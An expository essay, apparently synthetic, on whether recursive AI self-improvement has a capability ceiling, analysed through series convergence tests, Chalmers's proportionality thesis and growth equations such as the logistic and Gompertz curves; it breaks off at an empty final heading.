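# Self-improvement whose gains add up to a bounded total

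## A chain of self-improving systems and the sum of its gains

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to improve itself or its successor, and the improved system does the same in turn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on such processes, lists modest early examples, including AI systems that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and others that help to write the code for new AI systems. Each round of improvement may bring a smaller gain than the one before, perhaps because the easy improvements come first, or because a cleverer system is only slightly better at building its successor. People who expect much more from the process usually picture each round as larger or faster than the last. If the gains shrink, capability may approach a level that it never passes, or it may keep rising past every level, but more slowly,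 depending on how fast the gains shrink.

### Good's argument as a sequence of levels

The argument that machines could improve machines without end comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

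Suppose some measure gives each system a number for its capability. Listed in order, these numbers form a sequence. The starting level, which may be that of the human designers, is A₀. The next system has level A₁, its successor has level A₂, and so on. A step is one round of improvement, from one system to the next, so Aₙ is the level after n steps. The gain of a step is the rise in level, Aₙ₊₁ − Aₙ, and the fractional gain is that rise divided by the level before the step. A step from 100 to 110 has a gain of 10 points and a fractional gain of 10%, which is the same as multiplying the level by 1.1.

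The level after n steps is the starting level plus all the gains so far:

Aₙ = A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (Aₙ − Aₙ₋₁)

How far the chain gets therefore depends on the sum of its gains. Good's premises make every gain positive, since each machine is better than its maker, but they do not specify how large the gains are. Positive gains can add up to a limited total. In the sequence 100, 110, 115, 117.5, 118.75, each gain is half of the last, and if the pattern continues, the level rises forever but stays below 120. To get from "better" to "far behind", Good needed an assumption about how large the gains remain.

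### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), called that assumption the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument for an intelligence explosion.

His formal version compares any two systems in the chain. Write G(x) for the level of a system x, and G′(x) for the highest level of any system that x can create. The thesis holds if, whenever a system a stands above a system b,

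G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Suppose human designers, at level 100, can build a system at level 110 but nothing better. That system is 10% above its designers, so by the thesis, the best system it can build is at least 10% above the best they could build, which puts it at 121 or higher. The same reasoning gives at least 133.1 for the next step, and at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ after n steps. The level more than doubles after eight steps and passes a hundred times the starting level after forty-nine. Chalmers gives a hundredfold increase as an example of what superintelligence might require.

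Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only among systems of some suitable type, and only for enough steps (he suggests a hundred or so) to reach the level that interests the forecaster. He also assumes that each system uses its capacity to build a better one. A war or a decision to stop could end the chain early, regardless of the size of the gains.

### The halving example

Chalmers's own illustration of how the thesis might fail is a chain in which each fractional gain is half of the last. A 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields only 2.5% in the one after, and so on. He does not work out where such a chain ends, but the arithmetic is short. Put the start at 100, multiply by 1.1, then by 1.05, then by 1.025, and keep going:

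| Step | Fractional gain | Gain in points | Level after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.00 | 110.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 5.50 | 115.50 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 2.89 | 118.39 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 1.48 | 119.87 |
| 5 | 0.625% | 0.75 | 120.62 |
| 10 | about 0.02% | 0.02 | 121.35 |

The first two steps bring nearly three quarters of the chain's total gain. After ten steps, the remaining fractional gains add up to about 0.02% and lift the level to roughly 121.37. The factors 1.1, 1.05, 1.025 and so on multiply to about 1.21, so even after a thousand generations the newest system would be only about 21% above the original designers.

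A series is a sum of infinitely many terms, which mathematicians evaluate by looking at its running totals. For 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, the running totals are 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on. Each new term covers half the remaining distance to 20, so the totals come as close to 20 as anyone likes but never pass it. Here 20 is the limit of the running totals, and a series of positive terms with such a limit has a bounded total. Chalmers's percentages add up to 20 in the same way. The chain gains 21.4% rather than 20% because each percentage applies to a level that earlier steps have already raised. From a starting level of 100, for example, the second step adds 5% of 110, which is 5.5 points.

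A ceiling is the finite level that capability approaches when the total of the gains is bounded. In this example the ceiling is 121.37. Much better systems may be possible, but a chain with these particular gains never reaches them. Chalmers lists a separate obstacle, an upper limit in the space of possible intelligences, beyond which there is nothing to build. A forecaster who sees a chain level off would want to know which limit is responsible, because a new method of design could get past a ceiling that belongs only to the old method.

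The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012) that the argument for an explosion is unsound, because increases that get exponentially smaller will reach a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already exclude such a chain. He counts a system as the next member only if it exceeds its maker by at least a fixed amount, δ (delta), equal to the first gain.

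The answer is correct, but it leaves open whether the chain continues. Because the definition requires a minimum gain at each step, the levels eventually pass every number if the chain continues indefinitely. In the halving example, the first new system is 10 points above its designers but can build only a system 5.5 points above itself, so by Chalmers's definition the chain ends after one step. Chalmers concedes that one may still question the premise that each system has a successor with the required gain. He calls the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had concentrated on it. He finds the thesis fairly plausible, though he also counts diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

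### Shrinking gains, bounded totals and the length of a step

Discussions of diminishing returns often conflate whether the gains shrink, whether their total is bounded, and how long the steps take. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

A chain that starts at 100 and gains 10 points at every step goes to 110, 120, 130 and so on. Its fractional gains fall from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3% and keep falling. The proportionality thesis fails here as well, since 120 is less than 10% above 110. Yet the level reaches 1,000 after ninety steps and eventually passes any number. Even gains that shrink in points can add up without bound if they shrink slowly enough, and mathematicians have exact tests for how slowly they must shrink. The proportionality thesis is thus sufficient but not necessary for unlimited growth, so refuting it does not show that there is a ceiling.

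The ceiling, if there is one, may still be very far away. Suppose a chain starts with the same 10% gain as the halving chain, but each later gain is 1% smaller than the last instead of 50% smaller, giving 10%, 9.9%, 9.8% and so on. This chain also has a ceiling, for the same reason, but it is about 17,000 times the starting level. The headroom, meaning the distance between the present level and the ceiling, was only a fifth of the starting level in the halving chain, even though the two chains have the same first gain and their second gains differ by only about five percentage points.

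The time each step takes, called the generation time, is a separate quantity. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, an argument he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computers design faster computers, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, designers who run twice as fast need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These times form a series like the one above and add up to four years.

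Infinitely many of those shrinking steps fit into four years, so with a steady 10% gain per step, the level passes every finite number before the four years are up. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule this out as a literal prediction. If the gains halve at each step instead, the level ends at 121.37 after the same four years. If every step takes two years, the steady 10% chain needs ninety-eight years to pass a hundredfold increase, while the halving chain has almost nothing left to gain after its first ten steps, which take twenty years.

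The general theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that the level goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up without bound. If the generation time is fixed, even enormous gains never take the level to infinity at a finite date. Tiny gains can do so if they add up without bound and the generation times shrink quickly enough. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that generation times can shrink indefinitely. Developing the next technology for printing chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Changes to the software around a model may take seconds, but they are only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher.

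### Consequences for forecasts

Good's forecast was that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Thorstad, who argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that artificial agents would quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than their creators. A total gain of 21% falls far short of that, however quickly the steps follow one another, while a ceiling at 17,000 times the starting level would leave ample room for it. So a forecaster can accept that gains will shrink, and that they have a ceiling, without giving up Good's forecast, provided the ceiling is high enough. The main disagreement is about how far the ceiling is above the starting level, since few dispute that there is one. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reports a general expectation that capability will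 level off somewhere.

A low ceiling on intelligence would not by itself make the process harmless or slow. Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, and in his reply he imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. Such a being need not be much smarter than those physicists. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if AI systems made progress ten times faster but did not otherwise change its course, each year would bring a decade's worth of advances. The gains per step would be the same as those human researchers would have made, and progress would reach any ceiling in a tenth of the time.

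## How fast gains must shrink for the total to stay bounded

In a chain of self-improving systems, the total gain stays bounded only if the gains shrink fast enough. The border lies close to gains proportional to 1/n, where n is the step number. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, though slowly. Gains of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink faster, and their total is bounded.

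A series converges if its running totals approach a finite limit, and diverges otherwise. When all the terms are positive, as the gains here are, the running totals of a diverging series eventually exceed any number.

### Gains that go to zero and still add up without limit

The total can stay bounded only if the gains approach zero. If the running total approaches 20, then late in the chain the totals before and after a step are both very close to 20, so the gain from that step, which is the difference between them, must be tiny. If the gains never fall below some fixed positive amount, however small, the total grows without limit. For example, a gain of 0.001 points at every step adds a full point every thousand steps.

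Gains that approach zero may nevertheless have an unbounded total. The standard counterexample, which appears in the university lecture notes *Convergence of infinite sums*, is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Nicole Oresme proved in the fourteenth century that it diverges, and his idea was to put the terms into groups:

1 + 1/2 + (1/3 + 1/4) + (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) + (1/9 + … + 1/16) + …

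The first bracket has two terms of at least 1/4 each, so it adds at least 1/2. The next has four terms of at least 1/8 each, and the one after that has eight terms of at least 1/16 each, so they also add at least 1/2 each. Since there are infinitely many brackets and each adds at least 1/2, the total grows without bound.

But each bracket is twice as long as the one before, so the total grows very slowly. According to MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, the harmonic series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 1.5 × 10⁴³ terms to pass 100.

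### Testing a rate of decline

The simplest test, the ratio test, compares each gain with the one before it. If, from some step onwards, each gain is at most q times the previous one, for some fixed q less than 1, the total is bounded. After a gain of g, the later gains are at most gq, gq², gq³ and so on, so the gains from g onwards add up to at most g + gq + gq² + … = g / (1 − q). Chalmers's halving example passes the test with q = 1/2, and so does any chain with the exponentially shrinking increases that McDermott had in mind.

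The fraction q must be the same for every gain, so it is not enough for each gain to be smaller than the last. In the harmonic series, the hundredth term is 99% of the ninety-ninth and the thousandth is 99.9% of the one before it, so no fixed fraction below 1 works. The ratio also approaches 1 in the series 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on, where the hundredth term is about 98% of the ninety-ninth. The ratio test therefore cannot separate the two series, even though the harmonic series diverges and the series of 1/n² converges.

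Oresme's grouping can. Take the terms 1/n² and again put them into brackets of two, four, eight and so on, this time starting with the second term. The first bracket, 1/4 + 1/9, is less than two terms of 1/4, or 1/2. The next is less than four terms of 1/16, or 1/4, and the one after that is less than eight terms of 1/64, or 1/8. The whole series therefore stays below 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 2. (Its exact total is π²/6, about 1.645.)

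The argument works for any power p. The series of 1/n^p converges exactly when p is greater than 1. Its brackets are at most 2/2^p, 4/4^p, 8/8^p and so on, and each bound is the previous one multiplied by 2^(1−p). When p is greater than 1, this factor is below 1, so the ratio test shows that the total is bounded. When p is 1 or less, the terms are at least as large as those of the harmonic series, so the series diverges. The total grows as p falls towards 1, from about 10.6 at p = 1.1 to about 100.6 at p = 1.01.

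A more flexible tool, the integral test, compares the sum of the gains with the area under a smoothly falling curve f(x), whose height at each whole number n is the gain at step n. Each gain is also the area of a rectangle of that height and one unit wide. Rectangles drawn to the left of their numbers fit under the curve, and rectangles drawn to the right stick out above it, so the sum and the area under the curve differ by at most the first gain. Either both are finite or both are infinite. *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series* (Niculescu and Prăjitură, 2012) credits Colin Maclaurin and Augustin-Louis Cauchy with a sharper version, in which the difference between the sum and the area approaches a constant.

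The total of the harmonic series after n steps is close to log n + 0.577, where log n is the natural logarithm of n and equals the area under 1/x from 1 to n. Each doubling of the number of steps adds about 0.69 to the total, whether the number goes from 10 to 20 or from a billion to two billion. Areas also show how much a convergent series still has to gain. For 1/n², the area under 1/x² beyond n shows that roughly 1/n remains after n steps.

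### Three chains with the same first gain

These tests apply to sums, and fractional gains multiply. A chain with fractional gains x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on reaches the starting level times (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)…, and a pair of inequalities connects that product with the sum of the gains:

1 + (x₁ + … + xₙ) ≤ (1 + x₁) × … × (1 + xₙ) ≤ e^(x₁ + … + xₙ)

The left half holds because multiplying out the brackets gives 1 plus each of the x's plus products of the x's, which are all positive. The right half holds because 1 + x is never greater than e^x, where e is about 2.718. The level of a chain is therefore bounded exactly when the sum of its fractional gains is bounded. The right half limits the level when the sum is bounded, and the left half shows that the level grows without limit when the sum does. For the halving chain, the inequalities place the final factor between 1.2 and 1.221, and the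 actual factor is 1.214.

Three chains each start at 100 and gain 10% at the first step. In the first chain, each fractional gain is half the previous one. In the second, the fractional gain at step n is 10%/n, and in the third it is 10%/n².

| Level after step | Gains halve | Gains of 10%/n | Gains of 10%/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.00 | 110.00 | 110.00 |
| 2 | 115.50 | 115.50 | 112.75 |
| 3 | 118.39 | 119.35 | 114.00 |
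| 4 | 119.87 | 122.33 | 114.72 |
| 10 | 121.35 | 133.05 | 116.17 |
| 100 | 121.37 | 166.7 | 117.16 |
| 1,000 | 121.37 | 209.7 | 117.27 |
| Ceiling | 121.37 | none | 117.28 |

The halving chain and the 10%/n chain both gain 10% and then 5%. At the third step, the halving chain gains 2.5% and the 10%/n chain gains 3.3%, which leaves their levels less than a point apart. By then the halving chain is close to its ceiling, but the 10%/n chain has no ceiling.

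The 10%/n chain has no ceiling, but it grows slowly. Its level rises roughly as the tenth root of the number of steps, so each doubling takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many steps as the one before. The chain reaches twice its starting level after about 620 steps, four times after about 637,000, and ten times after about six billion.

The size of the first gain strongly affects how fast the level grows, but not whether it has a ceiling. With gains of 20%/n instead of 10%/n, the chain doubles after only 21 steps. In general, gains of c/n, where c is the first fractional gain, make the level grow roughly as n^c, so c = 1 adds about the same number of points at each step. The chain 100, 110, 120, 130 from the previous section grows this way. Its fractional gains are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, which are practically the same as 1/n for large n.

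The 10%/n² chain shows that slowly declining gains need not lead to a high ceiling. From the seventh step onwards, its gains are larger than the halving chain's, and after ten steps it still has almost 1% to gain, compared with about 0.02% for the halving chain. Its ceiling is still lower, because its second gain was 2.5% instead of 5%. The early gains are the largest, and here they mostly determine how high the ceiling is. Whether there is a ceiling at all depends only on the late gains, since changing any finite number of steps changes the total by a finite amount.

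A chain whose gains shrink only just fast enough to keep the total bounded can still have a very high ceiling. If the gain at step n is 10%/n^1.01, the ceiling is about 23,000 times the starting level. After 1,000 steps, this chain has reached about 2.05 times its starting level, compared with 2.10 times for a chain with gains of 10%/n. After 10³⁰ steps, it has reached only about 150 times its starting level.

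### Refining the border below 1/n

Gains that shrink faster than 1/n can still add up to an unbounded total. Niels Henrik Abel showed this in 1828 with the series of 1/(n log n), which starts at n = 2 because log 1 is zero. Its nth term multiplied by n is 1/log n, which goes to zero, but the series diverges. This example refuted the mathematician Louis Olivier, who, as Niculescu and Prăjitură recount, had claimed in 1827 that a series of steadily decreasing positive terms converges exactly when n times the nth term goes to zero.

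The integral test shows why. To find the area under 1/(x log x), measure the horizontal axis by u = log x instead of x. The area then becomes the area under 1/u, which is the harmonic case again, and it grows as log u, or log log x. That passes every number, though extremely slowly. The same change of variable turns 1/(x (log x)²) into 1/u², whose area is finite. A series of 1/(n (log n)^q) therefore converges exactly when q exceeds 1, just as 1/n^p converges exactly when p exceeds 1. Renfro (2010), in *A neat infinite series sum*, an essay for calculus teachers, works through the substitution and shows that it can be repeated. The borderline case 1/(n log n) can itself be divided by powers of log log n. Again the first power diverges and any higher power converges, and the new borderline case can be divided by powers of log log log n, and so on without end:

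- 1/n diverges, and 1/n^p converges for every p above 1.
- 1/(n log n) diverges, and 1/(n (log n)^p) converges for every p above 1.
- 1/(n log n log log n) diverges, and 1/(n log n (log log n)^p) converges for every p above 1.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies these series to self-improvement. A system that adds only 1/n to its capability after the nth round eventually passes any given level, and so does one that adds only 1/(n log n) or 1/(n log n log log n).

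The sum of 1/(n log n), starting from n = 2, grows without bound, but very slowly. It passes 3 after 8,690 terms and 5 only after about 10²⁹. A chain completing a billion steps every second since the Big Bang would not yet have reached 10²⁹ steps. According to Renfro, who takes his figures from the mathematician Ralph Boas, the number of terms needed to reach 20 has about 100 million digits. If each fractional gain were 10% of the corresponding term, starting with 7.2%, the level would be less than 65% above its start after 10²⁹ steps.

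Half of Olivier's claim is true, and it helps in recognising a ceiling. If the gains decrease steadily and their total is bounded, then n times the nth gain must go to zero. The gains in such a chain therefore end up smaller than any fixed positive multiple of 1/n, such as a tenth of 1/n.

The condition that the gains fall steadily matters because real progress is often uneven. Niculescu and Prăjitură give an example in which the gain is 1/n² at most steps but log n / n whenever n is a square number. The gain at step 100 is then about 0.046, hundreds of times larger than the gains at steps 99 and 101. These jumps exceed 1/n by a growing factor, but the total is still bounded because square numbers become rarer quickly enough. A chain with occasional breakthroughs may therefore still have a ceiling. Tibor Šalát and Vladimír Toma proved in 2003 that a weaker form of Olivier's condition holds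 in such cases. If the total is bounded, then for any fixed multiple of 1/n, the share of steps with a larger gain goes to zero.

### Why no rate marks the exact border

Each rung of the ladder comes closer to the border between bounded and unbounded totals, but there is no rate for which every faster decline gives a bounded total and every slower one gives an unbounded total. Khanmohammadi and Khanmohamadi (2020), in *From Uniform Boundedness to the Boundary Between Convergence and Divergence*, trace the question to Abel, Ulisse Dini and Paul du Bois-Reymond and describe the answer as well known. For any series with a bounded total, one can choose factors that grow without limit and multiply the terms by them while keeping the total bounded. For any series with an unbounded total, one can likewise choose factors that shrink to zero and keep the total unbounded.

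Abel showed that if a series has an unbounded total, dividing each term by the running total up to that point gives a series whose terms shrink faster but whose total is still unbounded. The terms shrink faster because the running total grows without limit. Over any stretch of the original series where the running total at least doubles, the original terms make up at least half of the running total at the end of the stretch. Each is divided by at most that total, so the new terms in the stretch add up to at least 1/2. Because the original total is unbounded, there are infinitely many such stretches, one after another, and the new total is unbounded too. Oresme's proof uses the same reasoning.

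If every gain is 1, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and dividing each gain by its running total gives the harmonic series. The running totals of the harmonic series are close to log n, so dividing again gives terms close to 1/(n log n). Niculescu and Prăjitură note that repeating this division from the harmonic series onward produces a sequence of diverging series, each growing more slowly than the last.

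The bounded case has an equally short proof, which Ash and Plaza (2020) fit on one page in *No existe una serie convergente que sea la mayor*. They divide each term by the square root of the remainder, which is the sum of that term and all later ones. The remainder goes to zero, so the division enlarges late terms by an ever-growing factor. The new total is still finite, as can be seen by marking the successive remainders on a horizontal axis. Each original term is the distance between two neighbouring remainders, and each new term is the area of a rectangle of that width that fits under the curve 1/√x. The rectangles lie side by side between zero and the original total, where the area under the curve is finite (twice the square root of that total).

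When the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the Ash and Plaza recipe produces a chain in which each gain is about 71% of the previous one. Applying the recipe again raises this to about 84%, and the total stays bounded each time. For any decline fast enough to keep the total bounded, there is a slower one that also does.

Du Bois-Reymond went further in 1873. Niculescu and Prăjitură describe his result that, for any endless list of diverging series, each slower than the one before, one can construct a series that diverges more slowly than all of them. The logarithmic ladder is such a list, so some series diverge more slowly than every rung, and a test based on the ladder will fail for some of them. Konrad Knopp, who wrote a standard textbook on infinite series, called it "quite useless" to look for a boundary between converging and diverging series, and attributed the idea of such a boundary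 to du Bois-Reymond. *Convergence and divergence testing theory and applications by Integration at a point* (2015) points out that du Bois-Reymond had disproved that idea.

Ordinary cases are clear even though no exact border separates bounded totals from unbounded ones. Gains that fall as 1/n² have a bounded total, and gains that fall as 1/√n do not. But without a border, a forecaster has no universal threshold for how much gains must fall per step to look up and compare with the data.

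### Practical and mathematical ceilings

A mathematical ceiling, like the halving chain's 121.37, holds however many steps the chain takes. A practical ceiling is the highest level a chain can reach in the steps it actually completes. An unbounded total rules out a mathematical ceiling but not a practical one. If a chain with gains of 10%/n has time for only 1,000 steps, it will stop at about 210. For anyone affected by the result, this is as much of a limit as the halving chain's 121.

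Near the border between bounded and unbounded series, knowing which kind a series is can mislead about the size of its total in practice. Niculescu and Prăjitury quote a pair of series from G. H. Hardy that differ only in the power of their last factor. The series of 1/(n log n (log log n)²), starting at n = 3, has a bounded total of about 38.43, and its first term alone is more than 34. The series of 1/(n log n log log n) is unbounded, but its total exceeds 10 only after 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰ terms. The bounded series stays far ahead of the unbounded one for longer than any physical process could last.

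For most forecasts, how high a chain of improvements gets in a given number of steps matters much more than whether its total is bounded. Boundedness would matter fully if the chain could complete an unlimited number of steps, for instance because each step took half as long as the last.

Whether a chain of gains has a ceiling also depends on gains that nobody has yet observed. After any finite run, however long, the chain has a ceiling if each later gain is half the one before it, but none if every later gain equals the last one observed. For example, a chain that gains 10%/n at step n for a million steps reaches about 4.2 times its starting level. If its gains then begin to halve, it will rise by only about another ten-millionth in total. A halving chain that starts at 100 with a 10% gain reaches 121.35 after ten steps and appears to be levelling off. If its gains then stay at about 0.02%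 per step, it will double about every 3,550 steps.

To estimate a ceiling from observed gains, a forecaster has to assume a form for the gains, and that assumption can determine whether there is a ceiling at all. Suppose the first two gains are 10% and 5%. If each gain is a fixed fraction of the last, that fraction is 1/2, and the ceiling is about 21% above the start. If the nth gain is 10%/n^p, then p is 1, and there is no ceiling. Under the second form, a small measurement error can also change the result. A second gain of 4.9% instead of 5% would make p about 1.03 and put a ceiling at roughly 32 times the starting level.

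*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion about whether capability could become infinite at a finite date. It argues that, without strong assumptions about the functional form, returns over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out such an explosion, because a shortfall in one stretch can be made up in another. The paper still counts measured returns as limited evidence and recommends also looking at how they are changing. The same caution applies to ceilings. Ten gains that halve in succession are a good reason to expect an eleventh half the size of the tenth if whatever made the first ten shrink is still at work. The gains alone don't show whether that cause will persist, so predicting a ceiling requires an explanation of why they shrank.

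## Equations that level off and equations that only slow down

The gains alone determine whether a chain of improvements has a ceiling, but when it reaches a given level also depends on how long the steps take. Some models keep the steps and give each one a duration, while others replace them with an equation for the speed of progress at each level.

### Steps with durations

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that, in models with steps, capability becomes infinite at a finite date exactly when the steps' durations have a finite sum and their gains have an infinite sum. If the durations add up without limit, only finitely many steps end before any given date, so capability is still finite then. If the gains have a bounded total, capability stays below a ceiling however many steps are completed. If both conditions hold and the durations add up to, say, four years, every step ends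 within four years, and for any level, some step takes capability past it. Capability therefore passes every level before the four years are over.

The series tests for the gains also apply to the durations, so durations that fall as 1/n are too long for the level to reach infinity in finite time, while durations that fall as 1/n^1.01 are just short enough. The paper illustrates the theorem with two extreme chains. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n units of time and multiplies the level A by 2^A. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after the fourth step, at about time 2.1, it has 620 digits, but it remains finite at every date. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to the level. The steps take about 100.6 units of time in total, so the level does reach infinity, but with one unit left it has risen by only about 461.

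The two conditions can hold or fail independently, which gives four combinations. In the table, every chain starts at 100, and its first step takes two years and gains 10 points.

| Duration of each step | Gain of each step | Level over time |
|---|---|---|
| always 2 years | always 10 points | passes every level, but is finite at every date (200 after 20 years, 1,000 after 180) |
| always 2 years | half the last | approaches 120 and never reaches it |
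| half the last | always 10 points | passes every level before year 4 |
| half the last | half the last | reaches 120 at year 4 |

When both totals are finite, the chain reaches its ceiling at a definite date, and it need not slow down beforehand. In the bottom row, the steps add 10 points in two years, then 5 points in one year, then 2.5 points in six months, so the level climbs at a steady 5 points a year until it reaches 120. If each step took a quarter as long as the last instead of half, the speed would double at every step, from 5 points a year to 10, then 20, then 40. The chain would then reach the same ceiling after two years and eight months, while still accelerating. Someone who watched only the speed of progress would have no warning of the ceiling. The model does not determine what happens after that date, because the chain has no last system that could build a successor.

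### What a ceiling requires in a growth equation

A growth equation has the form dA/dt = f(A), where dA/dt is the speed at which the capability level A rises and f gives that speed for each level. If f(A) = 0.1A, for example, capability grows at 10% a year.

A continuous equation can reach infinity in finite time even when the same rule, applied in steps of fixed length, stays finite. If dA/dt = A² and the level starts at 1, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A² is instead added to the level once per unit of time, the level goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and is finite at every date. In the equation, each improvement is immediately available for further research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a fixed delay, in which the speed depends on the level some time ago, also removes the infinity. The choice between steps and a continuous equation matters less for ceilings,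 since a level at which f is zero stops a stepwise chain too.

Climbing a small distance takes that distance divided by the speed f(A), so the time from one level to another is the area under 1/f(A) between them. Suppose f has no jumps and is positive at every level from 100 up to and including 1,000. It then has a smallest value on that stretch, perhaps 0.01 points a year. Climbing 900 points at that speed or faster takes at most 90,000 years, so capability passes 1,000. The same argument works for any other level, so capability can stay below a given level forever only if f falls to zero at or before that level.

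### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

The equation that economists usually choose is dA/dt = kA^r, where k is a positive constant and r is the growth exponent. When r is 1, growth is exponential, and when r is above 1, the level reaches infinity at a finite date. When r is 0, the level rises in a straight line. When r is negative, progress slows as capability rises, but kA^r is still positive at every level, so there is no ceiling for any r. For r below 1, the solution is

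A(t)^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

The right side grows without limit, and so does A, roughly as t^(1/(1−r)). With r = −1, A grows as the square root of time.

The same holds for dA/dt = e^(−A), whose speed falls faster than any power of A as A grows. Its solution is A(t) = log(t + e^(A₀)), so capability rises as the logarithm of time and eventually passes any fixed level. The table compares these equations when each starts with growth of 10% a year. In the last row, A is measured in multiples of the starting level.

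| Speed of progress proportional to | Years to double | Years to reach 10 times the start | Years to reach 100 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A² | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| A | 6.9 | 23 | 46 |
| √A | 8.3 | 43 | 180 |
| constant | 10 | 90 | 990 |
| 1/A | 15 | 495 | about 50,000 |
| 1/A¹⁰ | 1,861 | about 9 × 10¹⁰ | about 9 × 10²¹ |
| e^(−A) | 17 | about 81,000 | about 10⁴⁴ |

The bottom three rows show diminishing returns in the strongest everyday sense, since every further point of capability takes longer than the last. None of them has a mathematical ceiling, but all three have a practical one for any process that lasts only a century or two. Their totals are unbounded because their speeds fall too slowly for the gains to add up to a finite amount. With r = −1 the speed falls as 1/√t, and with r = −999 it falls as 1/t^0.999. Under e^(−A) it falls as 1/t, the continuous counterpart of the harmonic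 series, which also has no finite sum.

This bears on a common argument that ideas are getting harder to find and that self-improvement must therefore level off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the growth model of the economist Charles Jones, published in 1995, on which several recent models of self-improvement build:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the equation is a power law in A with exponent 1 − β, and A has no ceiling however large β is. If A measures the efficiency of AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, L rises in proportion to A and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β. For instance, if λ = 0.5 and β = 2,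 the exponent is −0.5 and efficiency grows without limit, in proportion to t^(2/3).

The paper attributes the lack of a ceiling to the power law. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r whether A is 10 or 10 billion, so the equation has no level at which improvement would stop. Whether a model has a ceiling is therefore weak evidence about AI, because the modeller decides that by choosing the form of the equation.

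### The logistic and Gompertz curves

The best-known equation that levels off is the logistic equation, which Pierre-François Verhulst devised for populations:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

Far below K the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential at the rate g. At K the bracket is zero. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for inferring genetic interactions in yeast* (2014) uses the equation for colonies that run short of nutrients or space. To solve it, consider the quantity K/A − 1, the headroom divided by the present level. The equation makes this quantity shrink at the steady rate g, so

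A(t) = K / (1 + (K/A₀ − 1)e^(−gt))

If the level A starts at 100, the ceiling K is 1,000 and g is 10% a year, K/A − 1 starts at 9 and falls to about 37% of its value every ten years. It reaches 1 after 22 years, when the level is 500.

The Gompertz equation, which Benjamin Gompertz devised in the nineteenth century to describe human mortality, replaces the bracket with a logarithm:

dA/dt = cA log(K/A)

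Here log(K/A) shrinks at a constant rate c. In the following table, both curves have the same starting value, ceiling and initial speed (9 points a year), so c must be about 3.9% a year.

| Year | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 232 | 211 |
| 20 | 451 | 349 |
| 30 | 691 | 490 |
| 40 | 858 | 617 |
| 60 | 978 | 802 |
| 80 | 997 | 904 |
| 100 | 999.6 | 955 |

Exponential growth from the same start would pass 600 by year 20 and 22,000 by year 60. Both curves stop accelerating at their inflection points, after 21 or 22 years, but at different levels. *Aging, Maturation and Growth of Sauropodomorph Dinosaurs as Deduced from Growth Curves*, which fits such equations to fossil bone, puts the logistic inflection at half the ceiling and the Gompertz inflection at about 37% of it. A forecaster who mistook the Gompertz curve for a logistic one when it stopped accelerating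 at 368 would expect a ceiling of about 736 instead of 1,000. The logistic curve comes within 5% of its ceiling after 51 years, and the Gompertz curve after 97.

The Gompertz equation also, oddly, implies ever faster growth further back in time, because its fractional growth rate, c log(K/A), rises without limit as A falls toward zero. In the example, a system at level 1 would have grown at 27% a year. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* reports that tumour experiments did not show such fast early growth, and uses exponential growth instead for all sizes below 1/e of the ceiling.

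The equation dA/dt = gA(1 − (A/K)^θ) connects the logistic and Gompertz curves. It gives the logistic curve when θ = 1, and its shape approaches the Gompertz curve as θ approaches zero. When θ is large, growth stays almost exponential until shortly before the ceiling K. With θ = 10, the inflection comes at about 79% of the ceiling.

### How a ceiling enters the equation

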